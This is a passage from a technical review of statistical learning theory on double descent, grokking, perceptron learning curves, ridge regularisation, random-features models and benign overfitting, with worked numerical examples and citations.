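The formulas for the fully trained perceptron give a rough estimate of the error during training. Suppose that a noise-free teacher with S = 1 depends equally on 500 fast and 500 slow features, and that the student has 1,100 examples. Until the student learns the slow features, they act as noise with variance 0.5. The load ratio for the fast features is 1,100/500 = 2.2, so fitting this noise adds 0.5/(2.2 − 1), or about 0.42, to the error. The unlearned slow features add another 0.5, for a total of 0.92. Over the course of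 training, the error starts at 1, falls to about 0.7, rises to 0.92 and then falls to zero. The rise would be much larger if the number of examples were close to the number of fast features, even though the load ratio for the whole model would then be far from 1.

Pezeshki and colleagues also found that training for a time t acts approximately like a ridge penalty proportional to 1/t. An explicit penalty of intermediate strength stops the student from learning the slow features, which leaves only a U-shaped curve. They saw a similar dependence on weight decay in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, when 15% of its training images had random labels. Stephenson and Lee tested the role of slow features more directly in *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021). When they deleted the image components with small eigenvalues, the epoch-wise double descent disappeared.

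*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) studies a two-layer linear network and identifies possible causes besides different scales, including the singular values of the correlations between inputs and outputs.

### Is grokking critical slowing down?

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training set and predicting new examples well. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 after training a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on modular arithmetic. A linear perceptron also learns slowly near its threshold, so grokking might be a form of critical slowing down.

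*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2024) calculates the delay for a linear student with a noise-free teacher and Gaussian inputs. It counts an answer as correct if its squared error is below a fixed cut-off. The training error weights each direction by its eigenvalue, so errors along slow directions barely affect it, while the test error weights all directions equally. Above the threshold, the test error late in training is therefore 1/(1 − 1/√α)² times the training error. This factor is about 12 at α = 2 and 380 at α = 1.11.

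Both errors keep shrinking, but the test error reaches the cut-off later. For a strict cut-off and learning rate η, the delay is approximately

ln[1/(1 − 1/√α)] / (2η(1 − 1/√α)²).

The training time is nearly 80 times as long at α = 1.11 as at α = 2, and it diverges at α = 1. The formula doesn't apply below this threshold, where the student never learns the teacher completely.

In this model, the sudden jump in accuracy comes from the cut-off. The test error falls smoothly, with no abrupt change in the student when the error crosses the cut-off. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump need not mark a switch from memorisation to understanding. They also say that their mechanism isn't a general theory of grokking, since some networks that grok develop special weight structures or have test errors that rise before they fall.

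*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) reports a rise of this kind in logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes. The data form two clusters that differ along one direction and vary randomly along the others. The critical point is α = 2, where the training examples become separable using the random directions alone. Just above it, the student first builds up large weights along those directions, and the useful weight overtakes them only much later. The delay grows without limit only if α approaches 2 and the random variation becomes very strong. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in other systems also occurs near critical points.

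Two studies of linear regression and a closely related model show that long delays can also occur away from the threshold. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression with many more weights than examples. Their standard experiment had 100 examples and 1,000 weights, so α was 0.1. Gradient descent fits the examples quickly because the non-zero eigenvalues are far from zero. But the student starts with large random weights, and only weight decay shrinks their components in the frozen subspace. The delay is therefore inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. For the standard settings, their bounds imply that the student fits the examples within about 1,500 steps but doesn't reach the same error on new inputs for about 12,000.

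The student gains little during this delay. Xu and colleagues counted a test error of 0.01 as success, but on their scale a student with all its weights at zero has an error of only 0.001. The late improvement in this experiment comes mostly from losing the random starting weights, so starting at zero would have avoided the delay.

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) obtained delays without weight decay. Each input contains one weak feature that always indicates the correct class and many random features that carry no information about it. The output is linear in the inputs, but the weight on the useful feature is the product of two trained numbers, so it grows slowly from a small starting value. The student first fits the training examples mostly with the random features.

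For n examples, d random features and a useful feature of strength ε, the basic time scale for learning the useful feature is

1/(2ε(1 − d/n)).

With 400 examples and 360 random features, this is 50 time units for ε = 0.1 and 500 for ε = 0.01. For any fixed ratio of examples to random features above 1, a weak enough feature can make the delay arbitrarily long. Weight decay isn't necessary and can prevent success. At ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 kept the student from ever reaching 95% test accuracy.

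Training slows further near the threshold. With 395 random features, the basic time scale for ε = 0.01 rises from 500 to 4,000 units. The weights on the random features also settle more slowly, and they disturb predictions even after the student has mostly learned the useful feature. Gning and Dohmatob's limiting formula gives an additional wait of about 2.2 times the basic time scale, or nearly 9,000 units, for this settling.

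The perceptron transition therefore explains delays that grow without limit as α approaches 1 while everything else stays the same. These include the delay in Levi and colleagues' model and the extra wait that Gning and Dohmatob found near the threshold. Beck and colleagues' result is similar but has a different critical point. Delays far from any threshold must have another cause, such as large starting weights in a frozen subspace, a weak useful feature or inputs on very different scales. Experiments can distinguish some of these causes. For example, halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay that Xu and colleagues describe, but a sufficiently small weight decay has almost no effect in Levi and colleagues' model above the threshold. Levi and colleagues report only preliminary results consistent with their account for the modular-arithmetic networks in which Power and colleagues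 observed grokking, so the cause there is still unsettled.

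## Calculations for other learning rules and loss functions

Least squares gives a linear perceptron one equation to satisfy per example, which is why its error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of weights. Other training methods impose different conditions on the weights, which move the peak to another load ratio in some cases and remove it in others. Most of the calculations that show this concern classification, where the teacher outputs only the sign of its weighted sum.

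### Least squares with a sign teacher

Suppose the teacher labels every input +1 or −1 and makes no mistakes. A linear student fits these labels by least squares and classifies a new input by the sign of its output. A student with the teacher's weights would classify every input correctly, but the fitted student's error still peaks at α = 1.

The peak arises because a straight line can't match a step. If the teacher's weighted sum z has a variance of one, the linear function of z closest to the label is √(2/π) z, or about 0.80z. This function gives 2.4 for z = 3 and 0.08 for z = 0.1, but the label is 1 in both cases. The inputs completely determine these differences, −1.4 and 0.92, but the differences are uncorrelated with each input, so no linear unit can predict them. In a large perceptron, they have the same effect as label noise.

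A sign teacher is therefore equivalent to a linear teacher with S = 2/π, or about 0.64, and label noise of variance σ² = 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. With these values, the results for the unpenalised linear perceptron also give the classification error. This error depends only on the overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors. To find the overlap, we divide the student's component along the teacher's direction by the student's length:

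- Below the threshold, the component is α√S and the squared length is αS + σ²α/(1 − α).
- Above the threshold, the component is √S and the squared length is S + σ²/(α − 1).

Substituting the values of S and σ² gives

- for α < 1, overlap² = 2α(1 − α)/(π − 2α);
- for α > 1, overlap² = 2(α − 1)/(π + 2α − 4).

The student misclassifies a fraction arccos(overlap)/π of new inputs. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) obtained the same expressions from a general theory of classifiers that minimise a convex loss with a ridge penalty. Its simulations with 1,000 weights closely matched the theory, and the error bars were barely visible.

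With no data, the student guesses and has an error of 50%. The error falls to a minimum of about 33% at α ≈ 0.62, then rises to 38% at α = 0.9 and back to 50% at the threshold, α = 1. It then falls to 37% at α = 1.1 and 21% at α = 2. A student with 1,000 weights has the same error with 624 examples as with about 1,190.

At α = 1 the squared error is infinite, but the classification error is only 50% because it doesn't depend on the length of the student's weight vector. As α approaches 1, the part of the student's weights that fits the differences grows without limit, so the teacher's direction makes up a share of the total that shrinks to zero. The resulting peak in classification error is very narrow at the top, and the error is already down to 46% at α = 0.99.

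### Early work on the peak

Belkin and colleagues brought double descent to wide attention in 2019 and reported that earlier researchers had overlooked it. Loog and colleagues replied with a list of papers that had described it for this kind of classifier. In the oldest, from 1989, F. Vallet, J.-G. Cailton and Philippe Refregier simulated learning curves for the pseudo-inverse solution on artificial data and found the peak.

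Vallet, Cailton and Refregier also proposed an explanation that year, in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (1989). They observed that the pseudo-inverse solution can classify its training patterns very well but new patterns relatively badly, and they related this problem to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training patterns' covariance matrix. Their explanation is close to the modern account, in which the smallest non-zero eigenvalues cause the poor performance on new patterns. They proposed two remedies, a linear one and a two-layer perceptron.

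In 1990, Manfred Opper, Wolfgang Kinzel and two colleagues theoretically analysed the pseudo-inverse solution for infinitely many weights. According to Loog and colleagues, the four proved that in particular settings the solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. This matches the overlap formulas, which give an error of 50% at α = 1 and a lower error on both sides.

Researchers in pattern recognition studied the same method under the name "pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant". Šarūnas Raudys and Robert Duin analysed its expected error in 1998. In the same year, Marina Skurichina and Duin reported that adding pure-noise inputs could improve the classifier when the number of examples equalled the number of inputs.

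The overlap formula explains this. Suppose a student has as many examples as weights, and we double the number of inputs by adding random ones with the same variance. The teacher has zero weight on the new inputs, so S and σ² stay the same, but α falls from 1 to 0.5 and the error falls from 50% to 34%. The extra inputs carry no information about the label, but they help because the student can now fit the training labels with much smaller weights.

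In 2000, Duin published what Loog and colleagues consider the first model-size curves of this kind on real data. They describe two of Duin's plots as quite similar to the double-descent curves of 2019, but acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues went significantly further by finding the same shape in two-layer neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

### Classifiers without a peak

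The early papers already contained evidence that the peak depends on the training method. Opper and colleagues also analysed the perceptron of maximum stability, which classifies every training example correctly and places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest one. Its error falls steadily as examples accumulate, with no peak at α = 1. Loog and colleagues point out that the linear support vector machine, a closely related classifier, also had no peak in the experiments of Duin and Skurichina.

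The student, the teacher and the number of weights are the same as before. Only the training condition has changed. Least squares training aims for outputs of exactly +1 or −1, which no student can produce for every example once α exceeds 1. A maximum-stability perceptron needs only outputs with the correct sign. If a sign teacher labels every example correctly, its own weights meet this condition for any number of examples, so there is no training set size at which a fit is only just possible.

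Aubin and colleagues confirmed the contrast for two standard loss functions. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is zero when an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. The logistic loss keeps falling as the output moves further to the correct side. Neither loss produced a peak, and both lead to the maximum-stability solution as the ridge penalty shrinks to zero.

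The methods also differ when data are plentiful. Aubin and colleagues compared them with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest average error that any method can achieve on this task. For large α, the errors are approximately

- 0.24/√α for least squares, with or without a ridge penalty;
- 0.50/α for maximum stability;
- 0.44/α for the Bayes-optimal classifier.

At 100 examples per weight, the error is 2.4% for least squares, 0.50% for maximum stability and 0.44% for the optimum. Least squares improves slowly because the part of the sign that it can't fit acts as noise, however many examples there are. Logistic regression with the best ridge penalty does better than maximum stability, with an error a few hundred-thousandths above the optimum.

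A guarantee based only on the numbers of examples and weights must hold for the worst of these methods. Aubin and colleagues discuss the classical bound of this type, which applies to every setting of the weights at once and shrinks only as 1/√α. An earlier calculation by Andreas Engel and W. Fink showed that some settings do improve this slowly, so the bound can't be tightened to 1/α. Whether training achieves the faster rate depends on which weights the method selects.

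Changing the loss function does not help if the student has the wrong form. In another test, the teacher output +1 when |z| exceeded 0.6745 and −1 otherwise, which makes the two labels equally common. The closest linear function of z is zero, so for a linear student the labels are all noise. Logistic regression stayed at 50% error throughout. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier did not improve on 50% until α ≈ 1.39.

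### Thresholds at other load ratios

Logistic regression has its own threshold, beyond which no weights can classify the whole training set correctly. In the simplest case, where the labels are random, least squares can fit all P labels exactly only if α is at most 1. A perceptron needs to match only the signs of the labels, so it can usually fit nearly twice as many.

Thomas Cover calculated this limit in 1965. For P examples in general position, the probability that N weights can fit random labels equals the probability of getting at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When P = 2N, this probability is one half. With 100 weights, it is about 93% for 180 examples and about 9% for 220. The change becomes sharper as N grows, so as N goes to infinity, a perceptron can fit random labels if α is below 2 but not if it is above 2. Elizabeth Gardner obtained the same capacity in 1988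 by calculating the volume of weight space that satisfies all the examples, a method that physicists then applied to many other learning problems.

Restricting every weight of the teacher and the student to +1 or −1 gives yet another value. Several groups of physicists calculated in 1989 and 1990 that, if the teacher makes no mistakes, the student's error drops suddenly to zero at about α = 1.25.

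A counting argument roughly explains why. There are 2^N possible students, and each example eliminates those that misclassify it. Each label splits the students into only two groups, so identifying the teacher takes at least about N examples. It takes somewhat more in practice because the remaining students increasingly agree on the next label.

About e^(0.42N) students share 85% of the teacher's weights, and each misclassifies about a quarter of all inputs. The probability that such a student classifies all αN training examples correctly is about e^(−0.29αN). The average number that do so therefore falls towards zero once α exceeds 0.42/0.29, or about 1.45. Students with any other level of agreement are ruled out at a smaller α. This estimate is higher than 1.25 because a few unusual training sets are consistent with very many students, which raises the average. It still shows why the error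 jumps. The last students to be ruled out misclassify about a quarter of inputs, and after that only the teacher fits all the examples.

The transition is first-order because the error jumps. *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* rigorously proves perfect learning at the higher load ratio of 2.0821. Above that ratio, the probability that any other student with ±1 weights fits all the examples shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of weights.

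The threshold for separating labels matters more for double descent than the others, because many neural networks are trained with a version of the logistic loss. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) calculated this threshold's effect on test error. In its model, a sign teacher labels inputs with d components, and the student receives p fixed random features of those inputs, each with an adjustable weight, so increasing p enlarges the student without changing the task.

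With almost no ridge penalty, both loss functions gave a peak, but at different values of α. For the squared loss, the peak was at α = 1, where the equations become solvable. For the logistic loss, it was where the student first had enough weights to separate the two classes, which is also where the training loss reached zero. When the number of examples is very small compared with d, the features and labels are effectively random, and this threshold is at Cover's value of α = 2. With more examples relative to d, correlations make the classes easier to separate, and the threshold moves to a higher α.

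As the number of weights grows in this model, the logistic peak therefore comes first, when the student has at most half as many weights as examples. If we considered only the number of weights and expected the peak at α = 1, we would look for it in the wrong place. The peak's position also depends on the features. Random features that are perpendicular to each other separated the classes with fewer weights than independent random features.

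Gerace and colleagues used the replica method from statistical physics, which is not mathematically rigorous, but their simulations agreed closely with its predictions. Their result also explains why Aubin and colleagues found no logistic peak. When the student can represent a teacher that makes no mistakes, the classes are separable at every load ratio, so there is no threshold. If the teacher mislabelled a fixed fraction of the examples, a large enough training set would not be separable, and there would be a threshold.

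### The best ridge penalty and the Bayes prediction

A ridge penalty can also remove the peak in test error for least squares. For a linear teacher with label noise, we can calculate exactly how strong the penalty should be.

The Bayes prediction averages over all possible teachers, giving more weight to those that are more plausible in advance and that fit the training data better. Suppose that each teacher weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with variance S/N and that the label noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The probability of a set of weights w, given the data, is then proportional to

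exp[−(sum of squared training errors)/(2σ²) − N|w|²/(2S)].

The most probable weights minimise the sum of squared training errors plus (Nσ²/S)|w|², which is ridge regression with a penalty of Nσ²/S. Because the distribution of the weights is Gaussian, its mean is at its peak, so ridge regression with this penalty gives the Bayes prediction. No other method can therefore beat it under these assumptions. On the scale of the eigenvalues λ used for the unpenalised perceptron, the penalty adds σ²/S to each eigenvalue.

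A short argument gives the resulting excess error, R. Before training, the uncertainty about one teacher weight is its variance, S/N. After training it is R/N, since the N weights together account for the whole error. Each example provides a measurement of this weight, once we subtract the student's best estimate of what all the other weights contribute. Two things disturb the measurement, the label noise with variance σ² and the errors in the other weights, which add a variance of about R. For independent Gaussian measurements, the reciprocals of the variances add up. P examples therefore give N/R = N/S + P/(σ² + R), and dividing by N leaves

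1/R = 1/S + α/(σ² + R).

The error given by this equation falls smoothly through α = 1. Without the term 1/S, the equation becomes R = σ²/(α − 1), the error of unpenalised least squares above the threshold, which diverges as α approaches 1. Dropping the term amounts to treating teacher weights of any size as equally plausible. The error then diverges because the data hardly constrain some directions in weight space near α = 1, and without any expectation about the size of the weights, nothing else constrains them.

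The effect of the penalty is also visible in single directions. An unpenalised student adds an error of σ²/(Nλ) along a direction with a small eigenvalue λ, while a student that ignores the direction adds S/N. With the best penalty the error is

σ²/(N(λ + σ²/S)),

which is always below σ²/(Nλ) and never above S/N. At λ = 0.2 in the worked example, it is half of either. The student no longer has to choose between fitting a poorly measured direction fully and ignoring it.

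The table shows how the error depends on the penalty strength when S = 1 and σ² = 0.2. The values come from averaging the error of each direction over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of eigenvalues.

| Load ratio α | No penalty | One tenth of best penalty | Best penalty | Ten times best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
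| 1.1 | 2.00 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Even a penalty ten times too weak removes the divergence, though the error still rises slightly, from about 0.64 near α = 0.67 to 0.69 near α = 0.95, before falling again. A penalty ten times too strong removes this rise as well, but at α = 2 the student does worse than with no penalty.

The same rule explains why Aubin and colleagues found numerically that the best ridge penalty for a sign teacher was about 0.5708 at every load ratio, which they called a singular behaviour. For this teacher, σ²/S = (1 − 2/π)/(2/π) = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.5708. The ratio does not depend on α because the part of the sign that a linear unit can't fit stays the same however many examples there are.

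With this penalty, the classification error at α = 1 is 26% instead of 50%. At α = 2 it is 19%, only slightly below the 21% without a penalty. Ridge regression is not Bayes-optimal for this teacher, because it treats the part of the labels that a linear function can't fit as Gaussian noise, whereas the Bayes-optimal classifier uses the fact that the labels are signs. The best penalty therefore removes the peak but doesn't speed up the slow decline of the error at large α.

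### When the best penalty prevents any rise in error

These calculations assume an infinitely large perceptron. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best penalty prevents sample-wise double descent at any size. For a linear teacher, Gaussian label noise and independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, a penalty of Nσ²/S ensures that the expected test error never rises when the student receives another example.

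The proof splits the error by direction. Adding an example can't lower any eigenvalue of the summed input correlations, and with the best penalty the error along a direction falls as its eigenvalue rises, so the total error can't increase. This reasoning fails without a penalty, because the error along a direction can rise when its eigenvalue goes from zero to a tiny value.

The Bayes prediction unsurprisingly improves with more data when we average over all teachers, because a predictor could always ignore the extra example. The theorem is stronger because it holds for each individual teacher. It also covers any penalty above the best one, which is why the last column of the table falls steadily. An unlucky example can still make a particular student worse, so the theorem doesn't cover every training set.

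Nakkiran and colleagues proved a similar theorem for model size. The labels depend on many inputs, but the student receives only a limited number of random combinations of them. If the training set is fixed and the best penalty is used for each number of combinations, the expected test error never rises as that number grows. The combinations that the student doesn't receive act as additional label noise, so the best penalty has to account for them.

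The guarantee is limited because choosing the penalty exactly requires the noise level and the length of the teacher's weight vector, which are unknown in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest the usual substitute of testing several penalty strengths on a validation set of examples kept out of training.

The theorem can also fail when some inputs have noisier labels than others. In one counterexample, the student has two weights. An example has the input (1, 0) and the label 1 with probability 98%. Otherwise it has the input (0, 1) and a label of +20 or −20 at random. The best weights are (1, 0), so a linear student can represent the underlying rule. Yet even with the best penalty for each number of examples, the expected error rises from just under 8.157 with one example to just over 8.179 with two.

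Unavoidable noise accounts for 8 of that error, so the excess error grows by about 14%. The first weight needs almost no penalty and the second needs a very strong one, but ridge regression applies the same strength to both. A second example makes a noisy label in the training set more likely. The best common penalty rises from about 0.17 to 0.64, which also shrinks the useful weight.

For Gaussian inputs with correlations or unequal variances, Nakkiran and colleagues proved the result only for a modified penalty that depends on those correlations, which can be estimated from unlabeled inputs. They conjectured that the ordinary ridge penalty also works and numerically checked a sufficient condition for this in a variety of cases.

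In one of their simulations, the student had 30 inputs, 15 with a variance of 10 and 15 with a variance of 1, and the teacher relied almost entirely on one of the low-variance inputs. Without a ridge penalty, the test error peaked twice, near 15 and 30 examples. At the first peak there was one example for each high-variance input, and the contribution of the low-variance inputs acted largely as noise. The best ridge penalty removed both peaks, but its strength had to change with the number of examples.

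## Solvable models in which size and input dimension differ

Adding a weight to a linear perceptron also adds an input, so a larger perceptron has a different task. The perceptron therefore explains the peak at α = 1 better than it explains why larger models often do well.

In the worked example, with S = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the best overparameterised student has about 1.8 weights per example and an excess error of 0.69. As students get larger than this, their excess error rises towards 1, the value for a student that always predicts zero.

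### Inputs that add information

Size can help if the added inputs tell the student more about the same target. Suppose the teacher depends on a large set of inputs and the student receives only some of them. Since missing inputs act as label noise, each input that the student gains increases what it can learn and also reduces the noise. If M is the squared length of the teacher's weights on the missing inputs, the excess error for α < 1 is

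M + (S − M)(1 − α) + (M + σ²)α/(1 − α).

Hastie and colleagues let M shrink as a power of 1 + N/P. With a power of −1.5 and the noise level of the worked example, the best student with fewer weights than examples has an error of 0.985, barely better than predicting zero. The best student overall is now overparameterised, with 3.5 weights per example and an error of 0.87. The lowest error is still at a finite size, because once the student has most of the useful inputs, further ones add little information and the error climbs back towards 1.

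Missing information also causes a peak in a problem from oceanography. Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed sea surface temperatures at 44,219 grid points from up to 200 sensors. They described each map by the strengths of 100 spatial patterns, so the sensors correspond to examples and the patterns to weights. Without a penalty, the error typically spiked near 100 sensors, even when the measurements contained no noise, because real maps contain detail that 100 patterns can't describe. When they removed both this detail and the noise, the spike vanished and 100 sensors were enough for a perfect reconstruction.

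Hastie and colleagues obtain a benefit from size that doesn't reverse by making the target and all the inputs depend on the same few hidden factors. Each input is a weighted sum of those factors plus independent noise. Every added input is then another noisy measurement of the same factors, and the noise averages out as the inputs accumulate.

Their formulas show how large the effect can be with 20 hidden factors, 200 examples with noise-free labels, and inputs that are half signal and half noise. With fewer than 200 inputs, the test error is lowest at about 90 inputs, where it is about 0.33. It rises to 1.9 at 190 inputs and diverges at 200. It then falls to 0.10 at 400 inputs and 0.016 at 4,000, and levels off near 0.011. This error remains because the noise in the inputs acts like a ridge penalty and makes the student's predictions slightly too small.

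### Random features

In a random-features model, such as the classification model of Gerace and colleagues, the number of weights can grow while the inputs stay the same. *The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) solves the version trained by least squares with a ridge penalty. Each of N hidden units applies a nonlinear function, such as the rectified linear function, to a fixed random weighted sum of the D inputs, and training adjusts only the N output weights. N, D and the number of examples P all go to infinity in fixed proportions, so the error depends on two ratios instead of one.

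The model also describes some networks in which training adjusts every weight. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, explain that if training barely changes the weights, the change in the output is approximately the sum of each weight's change times the output's sensitivity to that weight at the start of training. These sensitivities are fixed random functions of the input, so training amounts to least squares on random features.

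With a vanishing ridge penalty, the error in Mei and Montanari's model diverges at N = P, even if the teacher is linear and its labels are noiseless. Only the variance diverges there in the perceptron, but with random features the bias diverges too. This is because a finite set of random nonlinear units can't reproduce a linear teacher exactly, and the part they miss acts as label noise.

We can check this with three examples and 1.5 rectified linear units per input dimension, which gives α = 2. The best possible combination of these units leaves an error of 0.31 on a teacher with S = 1. With this error added to the label noise of 0.2, the perceptron formula for α > 1 gives an excess error of 0.31 + (0.31 + 0.2)/(2 − 1) = 0.82. Mei and Montanari's formula gives the same value.

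The models behave very differently beyond the threshold. The table gives their excess error for S = 1 and σ² = 0.2. The middle model is the perceptron that gains inputs, with the power of −1.5, and the last model uses rectified linear units and three examples per input.

| Weights per example | Load ratio α | Plain perceptron | Perceptron gaining inputs | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
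| 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| no limit | approaches 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |

Mei and Montanari proved that, without a penalty, both the bias and the variance of the random-feature model fall steadily as N grows beyond P. In this case, the lowest error among students with fewer weights than examples is 0.77, and the largest models have far lower error.

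They attribute the benefit to what they call self-induced regularisation. Each hidden unit's output has a part that is linear in the inputs and a nonlinear remainder. With very many units, the remainders of two different examples are almost unrelated, while each example's remainder has about the same size, which has the same effect as a ridge penalty. A very wide student without a penalty therefore predicts like a ridge-penalised perceptron on the original D inputs. On the scale of the eigenvalues λ, the built-in penalty equals the variance of the remainder divided by that of the linear part, or 0.36 for rectified linear units.

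The best penalty for a linear teacher is σ²/S. If σ²/S is below 0.36, the built-in penalty is too strong, and the widest student with no explicit penalty does best. This threshold matches the critical signal-to-noise ratio that Mei and Montanari calculated, which is S/σ² = 2.75 for these units. Above 0.36, the widest student is still best but also needs an explicit penalty. Without one, its error at σ² = 5 levels off at 1.64, which is worse than the error from always predicting zero.

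This also limits what the model can explain. With three examples per input dimension, an ordinary perceptron with D weights has an error of 0.10 in the worked example, or 0.087 with the best ridge penalty. The random-feature student's error approaches 0.092 as its size grows without limit. Enlarging the student makes up for the error added by replacing the inputs with random features, but when the teacher is linear, it gives almost no advantage over the ordinary perceptron.

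Size also does not help with a nonlinear teacher when P and N are only proportional to D. The student learns only the linear part of the teacher, and the rest acts as noise. Mei and Montanari tested this with 300 examples and 100 inputs, using a linear teacher with label noise of variance 0.5 and two noise-free teachers whose nonlinear parts had the same variance. The three error curves were very close. A random-feature model needs roughly D² features to learn even quadratic functions of the inputs.

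### Fitting noise without harm

In both the hidden-factor model and the random-feature model, a large student can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out which inputs make this possible for the minimum-norm solution. It calls overfitting benign if the student fits every noisy label and its excess error still approaches zero as the training set grows.

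The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on be the variances along the principal directions. After setting aside the k largest, Bartlett and colleagues measure the size of the remaining tail by two effective ranks:

- r_k = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)
- R_k = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

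Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if all the remaining variances are equal, and are much smaller if a few of those variances dominate.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of P. Up to constant factors, label noise then adds an error of

σ²(k*/P + P/R_k*),

where R_k* is the rank R_k at k = k*. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from P examples. The second is the cost of fitting the leftover noise using the weak directions, and it is small if there are many more such directions than examples. Learning the teacher adds a further condition. The total variance divided by the largest variance, which is r₀, must be small compared with P.

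With 1,000 examples, 10 strong inputs of variance 1 and 100,000 weak inputs of variance 0.0001, α is about 0.01. The weak inputs have a combined variance of 10. Here k* is 10, and the expression in brackets is 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02. A direct calculation gives nearly the same value. Label noise of variance 0.2 therefore adds only about 0.004 to the error, even though the student reproduces every noisy label. If the teacher uses only the strong inputs, the student's weights on them are about 1% too small, which adds about 0.0001 to the error when S = 1.

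The noise does little harm here because any two examples have nearly perpendicular weak inputs, so the student can use those inputs to correct its output on one training example without much effect on the others. The thousand corrections are unrelated to the weak inputs of a new example, and their effects on its output mostly cancel.

The plain perceptron fails this test because all its inputs have the same variance. With many more inputs than examples, R₀ = N is large, so the noise adds little error, but r₀ = N is also large, so the student recovers little of the teacher's weight vector.

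Overfitting is benign only under narrow conditions when the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and their variances stay fixed as the training set grows. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances proportional to 1/(k^a ln^b(k + 1)) for the k-th direction. Overfitting is then benign only if a is exactly 1 and b exceeds 1, so that the variances fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are much broader when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, P. Even if the main variances fall exponentially, adding the same small variance to every direction makes overfitting benign, provided that the total added variance is small compared with P but not exponentially small.

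These conditions apply to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies solutions that minimise other measures of size, and shows that Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs can then give very different results, even for the standard sum of absolute weights. A training method that favours another kind of simplicity may therefore need different inputs for overfitting to be harmless.

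### Two peaks on one learning curve

A random-feature model has separate values of N and D, so its error could peak when the number of examples equals either one. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) found that both peaks can appear on the same learning curve in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*. (They swap the usual letters, writing N for examples and P for weights.) With 100 inputs and 1,000 trained weights, the peaks are at 100 and 1,000 examples, or α = 0.1 and α = 1. In a linear perceptron N equals D, so the two peaks coincide.

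The eigenvalues of the features' correlations explain the peaks. Once there are more examples than inputs, the eigenvalues split into D large ones, which come from the linear part of the features, and N − D small ones, which come from the nonlinear remainder. At P = N the smallest eigenvalues reach zero, as they do in the perceptron at α = 1, and the error diverges if there is no penalty. At P = D the eigenvalues of the linear part alone would also reach zero, but the nonlinear remainder keeps them above zero, so the peak there is lower and rounded.

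The peak at P = D is therefore the perceptron's peak, reduced by the random features' built-in penalty. This explains why d'Ascoli and colleagues saw it only with very noisy labels and nearly linear units. The tanh function is nearly linear for small inputs, and its built-in penalty is about 0.09. They saw one peak when the signal was twice as strong as the noise, and two when the noise was five times as strong as the signal. The best penalty is 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the built-in penalty is too weak by factors of about 6 and more than 50. With rectified linear units, which have a stronger built-in penalty, the peak at P = D was much smaller.

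The two peaks also respond differently to changes in training:

| | Peak at P = D | Peak at P = N |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free labels | disappears | remains |
| Averaging ten models with different random features | little effect | much lower |
| Small ridge penalty | little effect | much lower |
| Time of appearance in training | early | late |

Averaging lowers the peak at P = N because much of the error there depends on which random features the model has. A small penalty has little effect at P = D because the features already act as a larger penalty. The peak at P = N forms late because of the same critical slowing down that occurs in the perceptron.

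d'Ascoli and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks with three trained layers of weights and 196 random inputs. The pattern was less clear for images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. There, a broad region of overfitting at P < D replaced the sharp peak at P = D. The inputs' unequal variances offer a natural explanation, since they can split one peak into several, as in the simulation by Nakkiran and colleagues.

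Error on a learning curve can therefore rise far inside the overparameterised region, at a load ratio of D/N. When the amount of data is fixed and model size varies, the random-feature model's error peaks only at N = P.

### Deep linear networks

Adding weights does not always move the interpolation threshold. The weights of a deep linear network combine into D effective weights, one for each input, no matter how many there are. With 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the network has 2,002,000 weights but can fit at most 1,000 arbitrary labels exactly. Its threshold is at P = D, a load ratio of about 0.0005.

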